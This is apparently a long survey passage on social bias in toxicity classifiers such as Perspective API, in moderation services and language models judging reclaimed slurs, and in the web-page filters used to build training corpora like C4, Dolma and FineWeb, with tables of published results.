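The researchers tested the classifiers with sentence templates that had a gap for an identity term. Some templates were harmless, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all [term]". Filling the gaps produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, any difference in score between "gay" and "Canadian" must come from the term.

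Dixon and colleagues measured overall accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means chance. To measure bias, they chose a score above which a text counted as toxic and calculated the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences above that score. They calculated it for all template sentences together and for the sentences with each term t, and then added up the differences:

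False positive equality difference = Σ | FPR − FPR(t) |

The sum is zero if the classifier marks harmless sentences as toxic at the same rate whichever term they contain. A parallel sum for false negatives measures how much the rate of missed toxic sentences varies from term to term.

| Average or total over the runs | Original | Random text added | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
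| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Parallel sum for false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The repair lowered the false positive equality difference by 29% and barely affected accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding random text instead did not lower it. The control and repaired versions differed only in which passages the researchers added, so the comparison is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the bias.

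It also shows that much of the bias remained. The published figures presumably add up all ten runs, since two rates can differ by at most 1 and a single run over 51 terms could not total 74. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the repair and 10 afterwards. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired classifier still did not treat the terms uniformly.

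### The case of "bisexual"

The word "bisexual" was only a third as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. Yet it is second among the 50 terms in the paper's chart of false positive rates, after "queer" and ahead of "transgender", "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". The paper does not explain the chart's order, but the position of these six terms suggests that it runs from most to fewest false positives. If so, the word's frequency in toxic comments cannot explain its high false positive rate.

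Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later tested the same words in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective API, the free service through which Jigsaw offered its classifier to websites. Jigsaw had built the sixth version using the repair. The researchers ran both versions on template sentences and measured how often a harmless sentence with each term scored below a toxic sentence with another term, which should happen every time. They also measured how often it scored above a harmless sentence with another term, which should happen half the time. The second pair of columns converts their published measure into a percentage.

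| Term | Below other toxic sentences, version 1 | Version 6 | Above other harmless sentences, version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 43% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 57% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 67% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 93% | 99% | 91% | 82% |
| heterosexual | 96% | 100% | 87% | 76% |
| bisexual | 97% | 99% | 85% | 91% |
| queer | 99% | 98% | 78% | 88% |
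| female | 100% | 100% | 49% | 37% |
| straight | 100% | 100% | 24% | 33% |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else. "Bisexual" and "heterosexual" rarely caused errors that serious, but both pushed harmless sentences well above the normal range. "Straight" pushed scores down, probably because people mostly use it in other senses, though it can name the same group as "heterosexual".

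One possible explanation is that the classifier generalised from related words. Neural networks represent words as lists of numbers, and words used in similar contexts often get similar lists, so a learned association between "gay" and toxicity could carry over to "bisexual". Only about 38 of the 127,820 comments contained "bisexual", too few to correct such an association. Neither study tested this idea.

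Simple frequency doesn't explain the result for "queer" either. Nearly half of the Wikipedia comments containing it were toxic, twice the share for "lesbian", but Perspective's first version handled "queer" much better than "lesbian". The comparison is loose because Perspective may have trained on more than these comments. The imbalance in the data predicts which group of words the classifier will handle badly better than it predicts the score of any one word.

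### From templates to real comments

Templates isolate the effect of a term, but few people write sentences like them. Borkan and colleagues also point out that a list of terms misses comments that refer to a group in other words, such as "same-sex marriage". So they collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and had raters label them for toxicity and mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them.

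Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates, and mostly against the same groups. Harmless comments were most likely to receive high toxicity scores if they mentioned Black, gay or Jewish people, and least likely if they mentioned men, Christians or Asian people. For short comments about gay people, the first version's scores for harmless and toxic comments overlapped almost completely.

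The sixth version did better on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the harmless text, but its performance across comments of all lengths changed little. Scores did not improve for comments about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no text. The bias therefore shrank only where Jigsaw had changed the data, which agrees with the original experiment, although Jigsaw may have altered other things between the two versions.

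Borkan and colleagues also replaced the pinned AUC, a measure that Dixon and colleagues had introduced. It is calculated by mixing comments about one group with an equal number of comments from the whole dataset and taking the AUC of the mixture. If a classifier scores everything about a group too high, harmless comments about that group will outrank toxic comments about others, and the pinned AUC will fall. An ordinary AUC for comments about the group alone would not fall, because the toxic comments would still outrank the harmless ones.

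But the pinned AUC also depends on how many of the group's comments are toxic. In the forum data, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28.4% of those that mentioned gay people. For a group with an average share of toxic comments, a quarter of the comparisons in the mixture pair one of the group's harmless comments with a toxic comment from the whole dataset. For gay people, only about a tenth do. These pairs reveal false positives, so the measure is least sensitive to false positives for the groups that people attack most. It worked on the templates because half the sentences for every term were toxic. The two comparisons in the table above avoid the problem by measuring each kind of pair separately.

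### A biased model and an unfair use

Dixon and colleagues call a model biased if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They reserve "unfair" for how the model's use affects people.

Suppose a classifier gives every comment containing the word "gay" a high toxicity score. If a website automatically deletes high-scoring comments, it becomes harder to discuss anything to do with gay people there, which is unfair to those who want to. Another website might have moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" would then appear sooner, and other commenters would wait longer. If the moderators published each batch of comments together, the reading order would make no difference to anyone.

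The bias is the same in all three cases, so testing the classifier alone cannot establish who will suffer from it. Dixon and colleagues still want to reduce the bias because a developer cannot foresee all the ways people will use a classifier.

### The word "woman"

The word "female" caused almost no false positives in Perspective, even in the first version. In the forum comments, those that mentioned women were toxic slightly less often than those that mentioned men (13.7% compared with 15.0%). But the same fault appeared for women with other training data. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, found that a classifier trained on an existing dataset marked "You are a good woman" as sexist.

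A dataset of sexist posts contains many sentences about women. Unless its makers also collect ordinary sentences about women, a classifier trained on it learns to treat the word "women" as a sign of sexism. Who wrote the posts can matter too. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, note that very few users wrote most of the abusive tweets in one well-known hate-speech dataset, so a classifier could learn those users' habits instead of what makes a post hateful.

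As one remedy, Park, Shin and Fung added a copy of the training data with male and female words swapped. "Woman" and "man" then appear equally often in sexist examples, and neither word indicates the label. This method suits gender because most gendered words have an obvious counterpart. It would be harder to apply to "gay", since swapping it with "straight" produces many sentences nobody would write.

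### When the labels are wrong

A classifier can also learn to mark a group's speech as abusive because raters mislabelled harmless examples, a problem called label bias. The best-known case concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of the dialect were correlated with toxic labels in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. When the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was in, the raters became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Since the wording was the same, some of the original labels must have come from the raters' unfamiliarity with the dialect.

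Label bias is harder to detect than an imbalance because it affects the test data as well as the training data. If 100 of 1,000 comments in the dialect are toxic, and raters mark all of those plus 90 of the 900 harmless ones as toxic, a classifier that copied the raters perfectly would mark 190 comments. A test set labelled by the same raters would show no false positives, although the true false positive rate would be 10%.

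Imbalance and wrong labels also need different remedies. Adding harmless text can offset an imbalance even if every label is right, as most of the labels on insults containing "gay" probably were. To correct wrong labels, someone has to label the comments again, preferably someone who knows the dialect. Dixon and colleagues did not check whether their raters had wrongly marked harmless comments about gay people as toxic, so label bias may have contributed to the 3%. Their added harmless text would have reduced the classifier's bias either way.

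### Moderation services and language models

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues reused the templates to audit five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a marginalised group or a dominant one. More than six years after the fault was discovered, the word "gay" still raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effects for women and Black people were comparatively small, and OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

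The audit found a similar imbalance in newer data. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that researchers use to train and test classifiers, 85% of the sentences containing the audit's neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled hate speech. The estimate for "gay" in the Wikipedia comments was 58%.

A service can avoid false positives by marking very few texts as toxic. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements about groups in which the hateful ones avoid slurs, Perspective wrongly marked only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. By contrast, Google's separate text moderation service marked 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, though half of the 400 were harmless.

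Developers of chatbots use similar services to block unwanted output. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five of them on seven datasets, including descriptions of films and television shows. They divided the false positive rate for texts about each of nine groups by the rate for the whole dataset, so a result above 1 means that a service wrongly blocks texts about that group more often than average. The services wrongly blocked texts about most groups, including women, men and white people, more often than average, with slight variation between services. The exceptions were texts about straight people and Christians.

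The reasons for blocking differed by group. The services tended to mark harmless texts about disability as related to self-harm, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful. A single toxicity score would have hidden these associations.

General language models do much better on simple sentences. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, on hundreds of thousands of positive and neutral sentences about 125 groups, along with hateful ones. For positive sentences without slurs, the average hate score was below 0.02 for most systems and about 0.1 for Perspective and a Mistral moderation service. An average can hide a few high scores, but the failure on "I am a gay man" seems to have largely disappeared from models of this kind.

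The systems disagreed sharply when a positive sentence contained a slur. For sentences with slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores from 0.018 to 0.142. Either approach can be wrong, because people also use slurs for their own group with affection or pride, which linguists call reclaiming a slur.

Words of this kind still cause many false positives. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the automatic moderator of the streaming site Twitch, on more than 107,000 comments. AutoMod missed up to 94% of the hateful messages on some datasets, but when the researchers added slurs to them, it removed every one. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. AutoMod evidently relied on certain words, as the Wikipedia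 classifier had.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether language models can tell a reclaimed slur from an insult. They used 300 posts containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women, each judged by at least five members of the group in question. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only two of the eight models did better, GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service, and only after the researchers had added definitions to the instructions. WildGuard, a model built to check conversations with chatbots, marked every reclaimed use as harmful.

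The models did best on the slur against women and worst on the one against Black people, where agreement with the community's judgment was mostly below chance. Chance and Chang could not determine whether the difference came from the training text, the labels or the way people use the words online. All eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are from older generations, so newer ones may do better.

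Better instructions helped some models, but sometimes by making them more lenient rather than improving their judgment. When the instructions said that reclaimed language was allowed, the average score from ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for insults. This reduced false positives at the risk of missing more abuse. Llama 3's agreement with the community fell when the definitions were included.

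### The closure of Perspective

Perspective is still running in December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as its last day and offers no help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to measure the tone of online debate, to test language models and, in 29 of the papers, to filter training text. Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without assigning version numbers that users could refer to. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number marked toxic fell by 49%.

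Jigsaw was unusually open about the fault with identity terms. It reported the fault publicly, released data and held a public competition to reduce it. But it did not document who had labelled Perspective's training comments. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues conclude that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the raters, their instructions or the texts they saw cause Perspective to mark African American English as toxic too often. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions for raters.

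## Filters that decide which web pages are used for training

Most of a modern corpus comes from ordinary web pages. Developers discard most of the pages they start with because much of the web is spam, computer code, repeated legal notices, pornography or abuse. A filter that discards some people's pages more often than others' adds sampling bias.

The best-documented example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built to train the language model T5. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited both the text in C4 and some of the text its filters removed.

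### From crawl to corpus

Web training data starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes these crawls, and C4 comes from the one from April 2019. People who publish little on the open web are missing before any filtering. In a sample of C4's web addresses, 51.3% of the pages were on servers in the United States. For every 1,000 of these US pages, there were 34 on servers in India and fewer than one in Pakistan or Nigeria, although each of these three countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where the writers live, because many websites use servers abroad.

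Next, a program estimates the probability that each page is in English. C4's developers kept only pages that scored at least 0.99. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested four such programs and found that all of them gave lower scores to pages from Asia, even after controlling for topic. One program removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some pages scored low because the programs mistook the names of products, people and places for another language, and others because they contained the same text in two languages.

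C4's developers also applied simple rules, such as dropping pages with fewer than five sentences. They then removed every page that contained any word on a public list of about 400 "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to stop a search engine from suggesting those words as people typed.

Many later corpora add a quality classifier, which scores pages by how closely they resemble text the developers consider good. Developers also remove duplicates, often before this step, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Removing duplicates reduces the weight of widely copied text, which could help or harm a particular group. Neither Dodge and colleagues nor Lucy and colleagues measured this effect.

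Small differences can build up over several filters. If each of three filters keeps 60% of one group's pages and 90% of everyone else's, the ratio of the group's pages to other pages falls to about 30% of what it was in the crawl. This assumes the filters work independently. If they mostly remove the same pages, the loss is smaller.

### What C4's word list removed

To find the pages that the word list had removed, Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 twice with its developers' published code, once with the list and once without it. The removed pages were those that appeared only in the second version.

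| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages left by the other filters, but 21% of their tokens. The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens, while the pages that were kept averaged 427, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a blocked word. The other filters had already removed about 700 million pages, and the audit did not examine whose pages those were.

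Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the pages that the list had removed and used a program to sort them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other groups consisted of hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

The researchers then calculated the PMI between removal by the list and each of 22 sets of identity terms. Terms for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual") had the strongest association with removal, ahead of terms for race and ethnicity. Since "heterosexual" was among them, the result suggests that pages were removed partly because of their subject matter. The list includes the word "sex", which would explain why it removed pages about same-sex marriage.

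Most of the removed pages that mentioned these groups were offensive or sexual, which the list's users wanted to filter out, but a substantial minority were harmless. When the researchers read a random sample of 50, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Even if they read 50 pages for each word, the true shares could be anywhere from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

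### African American English in C4

Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page, using a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places where people posted them.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
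| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, 97.8% of C4's pages were in White-aligned English, 0.07% in African American English and 0.09% in Hispanic-aligned English. The filter's word list accounts for little of this imbalance. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that African American English made up only 0.11% of the pages even without the list.

The dialect program is unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check pages that the program had assigned to the dialect. They found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the pages that the program gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 42% removal rate therefore covers both real dialect and lists that resemble it.

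A second test by Deas and colleagues supports the direction of the finding. They used another program to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all of them were rarer after the word list was applied. Leaving out "is" had been the most common feature but became much less common, so the list also changed which kind of African American English remained.

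### Whose writing counts as good

OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier that distinguished random web pages from reference texts, which were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description. The rebuilt classifier adds up the weights of the words and short phrases on a page and converts the total into a probability that the page is "high quality".

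They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The writers were all students writing in the same genre, and the researchers could look up the wealth and education of each school's area. With other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county had an average score 6.9 percentage points lower than a school in an entirely urban one. The average score was 1 point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher.

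Each effect is modest, but they tend to occur together. The model predicts a difference of about 11 points between a school in an entirely urban county and one in an entirely rural county where homes are worth a quarter as much and the share of adults with degrees is 40 points lower. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location predicts its score poorly.

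Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The classifier therefore gives lower scores to people's writing about their own lives, regardless of its quality.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with other standards of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. For essays by learners of English, the assigned question affected the score far more than the examiners' grade did. One question, about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, raised the score by 67 points. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. These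 results are consistent with the classifier measuring how closely a text resembles its reference texts, rather than how accurate or skillful it is.

### Filters and self-descriptions

School newspapers are a small part of the web. Lucy and colleagues collected a much broader sample of 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. They used programs to extract the creators' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, and ran another page from each site through ten quality and language filters.

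For each classifier, the study examined whose pages scored in the top tenth and whose scored in the bottom tenth. If a classifier's scores did not depend on occupation, 10% of every occupation's pages would be in each group.

| Classifier's reference text | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit | correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
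| Pages linked on Reddit | game developer 43%, game designer 39% | home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
| Wikipedia | laureate 35%, soprano 33% | wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

The filters' preferences reflect their reference text. Reddit's users were 71% male in 2016, according to a survey that Gururangan and colleagues cite, and the classifier trained on pages they linked to favoured pages by people who make video games. The Wikipedia classifier put 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" in the bottom tenth. But one of the language filters put 29% of the pages by people who called themselves "mummy" in the top tenth, so the filters did not treat mothers consistently.

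In a study by Lucy and colleagues, the simple rules used to filter training data for DeepMind's Gopher model removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of those from sites about law. Many of the fashion pages were product lists that had originally accompanied pictures, so the rules may have removed little writing by or about women. The researchers did not measure race or gender, which people seldom state on the pages in the study.

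The filters gave higher quality scores to pages by individuals than to pages by organisations. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editing. They had also expected pages from richer countries to score higher, but these did not score significantly higher. As expected, pages associated with less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was weak.

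### Harm filters and mentions of women

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared seven filters on the same web pages, using five samples from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The study identified the people named in the pages by matching names with Wikidata. On average, a sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, of which 21.5% were of women. The table combines the results for Western people and for people from formerly colonised countries or minorities.

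| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase, a list of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.2% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
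| Quality classifier based on pages linked on Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women more underrepresented. The filters lower women's share fairly consistently, but by at most 0.3 percentage points. The quality classifiers raised it by much more. The word list probably had a larger effect in C4 itself, because one blocked word removed a whole page there but only a sentence in this experiment.

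Part of the difference between women and men reflects sexual content. Among Western women, "pornographic actor" was the occupation the harm filters removed most often. But the filters also matched harmless text. "Married to", a common phrase in biographies, was one of the Hatebase list's most frequent matches.

The quality classifiers were poor at removing harmful text. The one based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in what remained. The Wikipedia classifier also kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than other sentences.

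### Filters in recent corpora

Developers now often filter for educational value. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes the usual method. A large language model grades a sample of pages, and developers then train a much smaller classifier on those grades, because running the large model on a whole crawl would cost too much. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, applies this method to criteria such as accuracy and use of credible sources.

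These classifiers can also learn the wrong features. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier gave higher scores to short texts because its reference examples were short. The paper also found that quality filters help mainly because they remove bad text, not because the remaining pages resemble the reference examples. Developers may therefore be able to remove junk without requiring every page to read like an encyclopedia or a textbook.

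Filters that select educational pages seem to remove most African American English. Deas and colleagues looked for it in 12 open corpora and found that it made up about 0.03% of the pages in FineWeb, a large web corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that an educational classifier selected. That is a thirtyfold drop, although some of the lost pages were probably lists rather than dialect. In a separate test of 16 filters, most were more likely to keep texts in White-aligned English than those in African American English, especially among social media posts and song lyrics.

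Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones disclosed less about filtering than earlier ones. The reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not describe any filter for harmful text.

### Benefits and costs in trained models

The case for filtering is strong. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found in *What's in the Box?* that Common Crawl contains a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text even after filtering. Filtering can also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. According to *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), a model trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection performed about as well as one trained on ten times as many tokens of unselected text.

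But stricter filters do not always produce better models. *propella-1* (2026) cites a finding that standard rules discard 18% of high-quality tokens, and that switching the rules off for high-quality pages improves accuracy. In such cases, developers could keep more people's writing and get a better model.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured how filtering training data for toxicity affects a model. They trained one model on C4 and three on versions of C4 without the pages that had high Perspective toxicity scores. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often Perspective scored at least one of the 25 as toxic.

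| Share of C4 kept | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

The table could exaggerate the improvement because Perspective both selected the training pages and scored the output. However, human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

The filtered models became worse at predicting ordinary text, and the decline was greater for text about women and minorities and text in African American English, probably because Perspective is biased against some of these groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar effect when researchers made models less toxic after pretraining. The models became worse at continuing text in African American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap with other text.

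*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which filtering toxic text from training data reduced a model's toxic output but weakened its ability to identify toxic text and its general performance. A developer building a moderation tool may therefore need some of the text that a chatbot developer would remove.

### Hostile text that survives a word list

Dodge and colleagues warn that people can express hatred through hints and polite language, which a word list can miss. If the list also removes harmless pages about a group, the remaining text could portray that group more negatively. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments learned from a similar imbalance to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse.

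Suppose 1,000 pages mention "gay", of which 300 are pornographic, 100 hostile and 600 harmless. A list that removes 270 of the pornographic pages, 10 of the hostile ones and 150 of the harmless ones leaves 90 hostile and 450 harmless pages. The number of harmless pages per hostile page falls from six to five. If the list had removed 40 hostile pages instead of 10, this ratio would have risen to 7.5. The ratio falls only if the list removes a larger share of the harmless pages than of the hostile ones.

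The audit of C4 cannot show which of these happened, because Dodge and colleagues counted offensive and sexual pages together and read only pages that the list had removed. To find out, someone would have to sort the pages that mention "gay", both removed and kept, into hostile, pornographic and harmless ones.

Dodge and colleagues compared how C4 and a language model portray Jewish and Arab people. The model, UnifiedQA, is a version of T5 with further training. It answered 294,000 questions such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver, and its answers favoured Jewish people 67% of the time and Arab people 37% of the time. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 points in articles from *The New York Times* and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera, so the choice of websites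 can change how a corpus portrays a group. But the overall gap was only 1.4 and 2.0 points when measured with two other lists of emotionally charged words, and Dodge and colleagues do not claim that the gap in C4 caused the one in the model's answers.

None of these studies tested whether filtering with a word list makes a trained model portray a group with more hostility. Welbl and colleagues came closest, but they filtered with a toxicity classifier instead of a word list, and they measured how well the models predicted text about each group. A model can predict such text badly without writing anything hostile. Comparing general bias scores for models trained on differently filtered corpora would not isolate the effect of a word list either. A direct test would be to train one model on C4 and another on the version of C4 made without the word list, using the same number of tokens, and compare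 what the two write about gay people.

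## Women in 220 occupations, from the Dolma corpus to the OLMo model

Researchers can compare a model's output with its training text only if they have access to both. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, along with Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus from which it drew the model's training text. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal et al., 2024) uses them to compare how often women appear with 220 occupations in the corpus and in text the model generates.

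### Counting sentences in Dolma

For each occupation, the researchers searched Dolma for documents that mentioned it and sampled up to 100,000 of them. They split these into sentences and looked for those that contained both the occupation and a gender word. The list of male words has 15 entries: "he", "him", "his", "himself", "man", "male", "boy" and eight words for relatives, such as "husband" and "uncle". A similar list covers women. The male list contains no first names, so "John is a plumber" does not count.

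Thaler and colleagues took the occupations from earlier studies of bias and kept those that matched a category in US employment statistics. They replaced words such as "chairman" with neutral ones, but "actor", "waiter" and "headmaster" stayed on the list. A search for these words misses women described as actresses, waitresses or headmistresses. Other entries have several meanings. "He bought the latest model" contains "he" and "model", so the search would count it as a mention of a man who works as a model.

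Chance matters little in samples of this size, so any serious error would come from what the researchers counted. Even if only 10,000 sentences about an occupation contained a gender word, the standard error of women's share would be at most half a percentage point.

### Prompts and responses

The base model received 23 incomplete sentences for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". Thirteen were neutral, five praised the worker ("The diligent plumber excels at") and five criticised the worker ("The unmotivated plumber lacks"). Two instruction-tuned versions of the model received similar requests, such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber."

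Thaler and colleagues used four settings for choosing the next word, one of which sharpened the probabilities and two of which excluded unlikely words. They collected 50 responses for each combination, or 220 × 23 × 4 × 50 × 3 = 3,036,000 responses across three models. The paper reports over 16 million, and these figures do not account for the difference.

A response counted as female if it contained female words and no male ones, and as male if it contained male words and no female ones. The researchers discarded responses with both kinds of word or neither. Their percentages therefore describe only the responses that mention a single gender, and don't measure how often a model left the worker's gender open.

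Counting gendered pronouns is especially likely to miss first-person responses. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, rejected the method because 15.9% of the stories in one of their tests were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. One of the prompts for OLMo 7B, "I am a plumber, my name is", is likely to produce such text.

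### The stereotype score

To measure how lopsided an occupation is, Thaler and colleagues calculated its distance from an even split. "Homemaker" had the highest share of women in the Dolma sample, 84.8%, which leaves 15.2% for men. Its score is half the sum of the two differences from 0.5:

½ × ( |0.848 − 0.5| + |0.152 − 0.5| ) = 0.348

The score runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for an occupation with only one gender. An occupation with 84.8% men and one with 84.8% women would both score 0.348, so the score does not show which gender is in the majority.

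The average score across all occupations was 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the base model's output. A score of 0.25 means an occupation is split 75 to 25, and a score of 0.35 means it is split 85 to 15.

The paper also gives scores for 22 sectors of the economy, and their unweighted means are lower, at 0.20 for Dolma and 0.26 for the base model. Weighting each sector by its number of occupations gives about the same means. They are probably lower because the researchers pooled all the texts in a sector before calculating its score, so occupations with opposite majorities cancelled each other out.

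The cleaning sector, which covers homemakers, cleaners, housekeepers and janitors, supports this explanation. Its score in Dolma is only 0.02. If that were the mean of four separate scores, the 0.348 for homemakers alone would bring it to at least 0.087. The overall averages of 0.25 and 0.35, however, fit the paper's formula, which scores each occupation separately and then takes the mean.

### Fewer women than in the corpus

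In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Many of those 28 involved care, housework or support. For most occupations, women's share was lower in the corpus than in the US workforce.

Occupations with a larger share of women in Dolma generally also had a larger share in the base model's output. Thaler and colleagues found that this correlation was strong for every type of prompt and every setting. The type of prompt and the setting together explained only 2.2% of the variation in women's share.

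But women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's output than in Dolma. This is compatible with a strong correlation, since subtracting the same number of points from every occupation would leave the correlation unchanged.

The table shows seven of the 22 sectors. "SFT" and "Instruct" are the two instruction-tuned versions. The last three columns give the percentage-point change in women's share from Dolma to each model's output.

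| Sector | Score in Dolma | Score, base model | Change, base model | Change, SFT | Change, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | 0.27 | 0.40 | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.21 | 0.35 | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Life and social science | 0.24 | 0.28 | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
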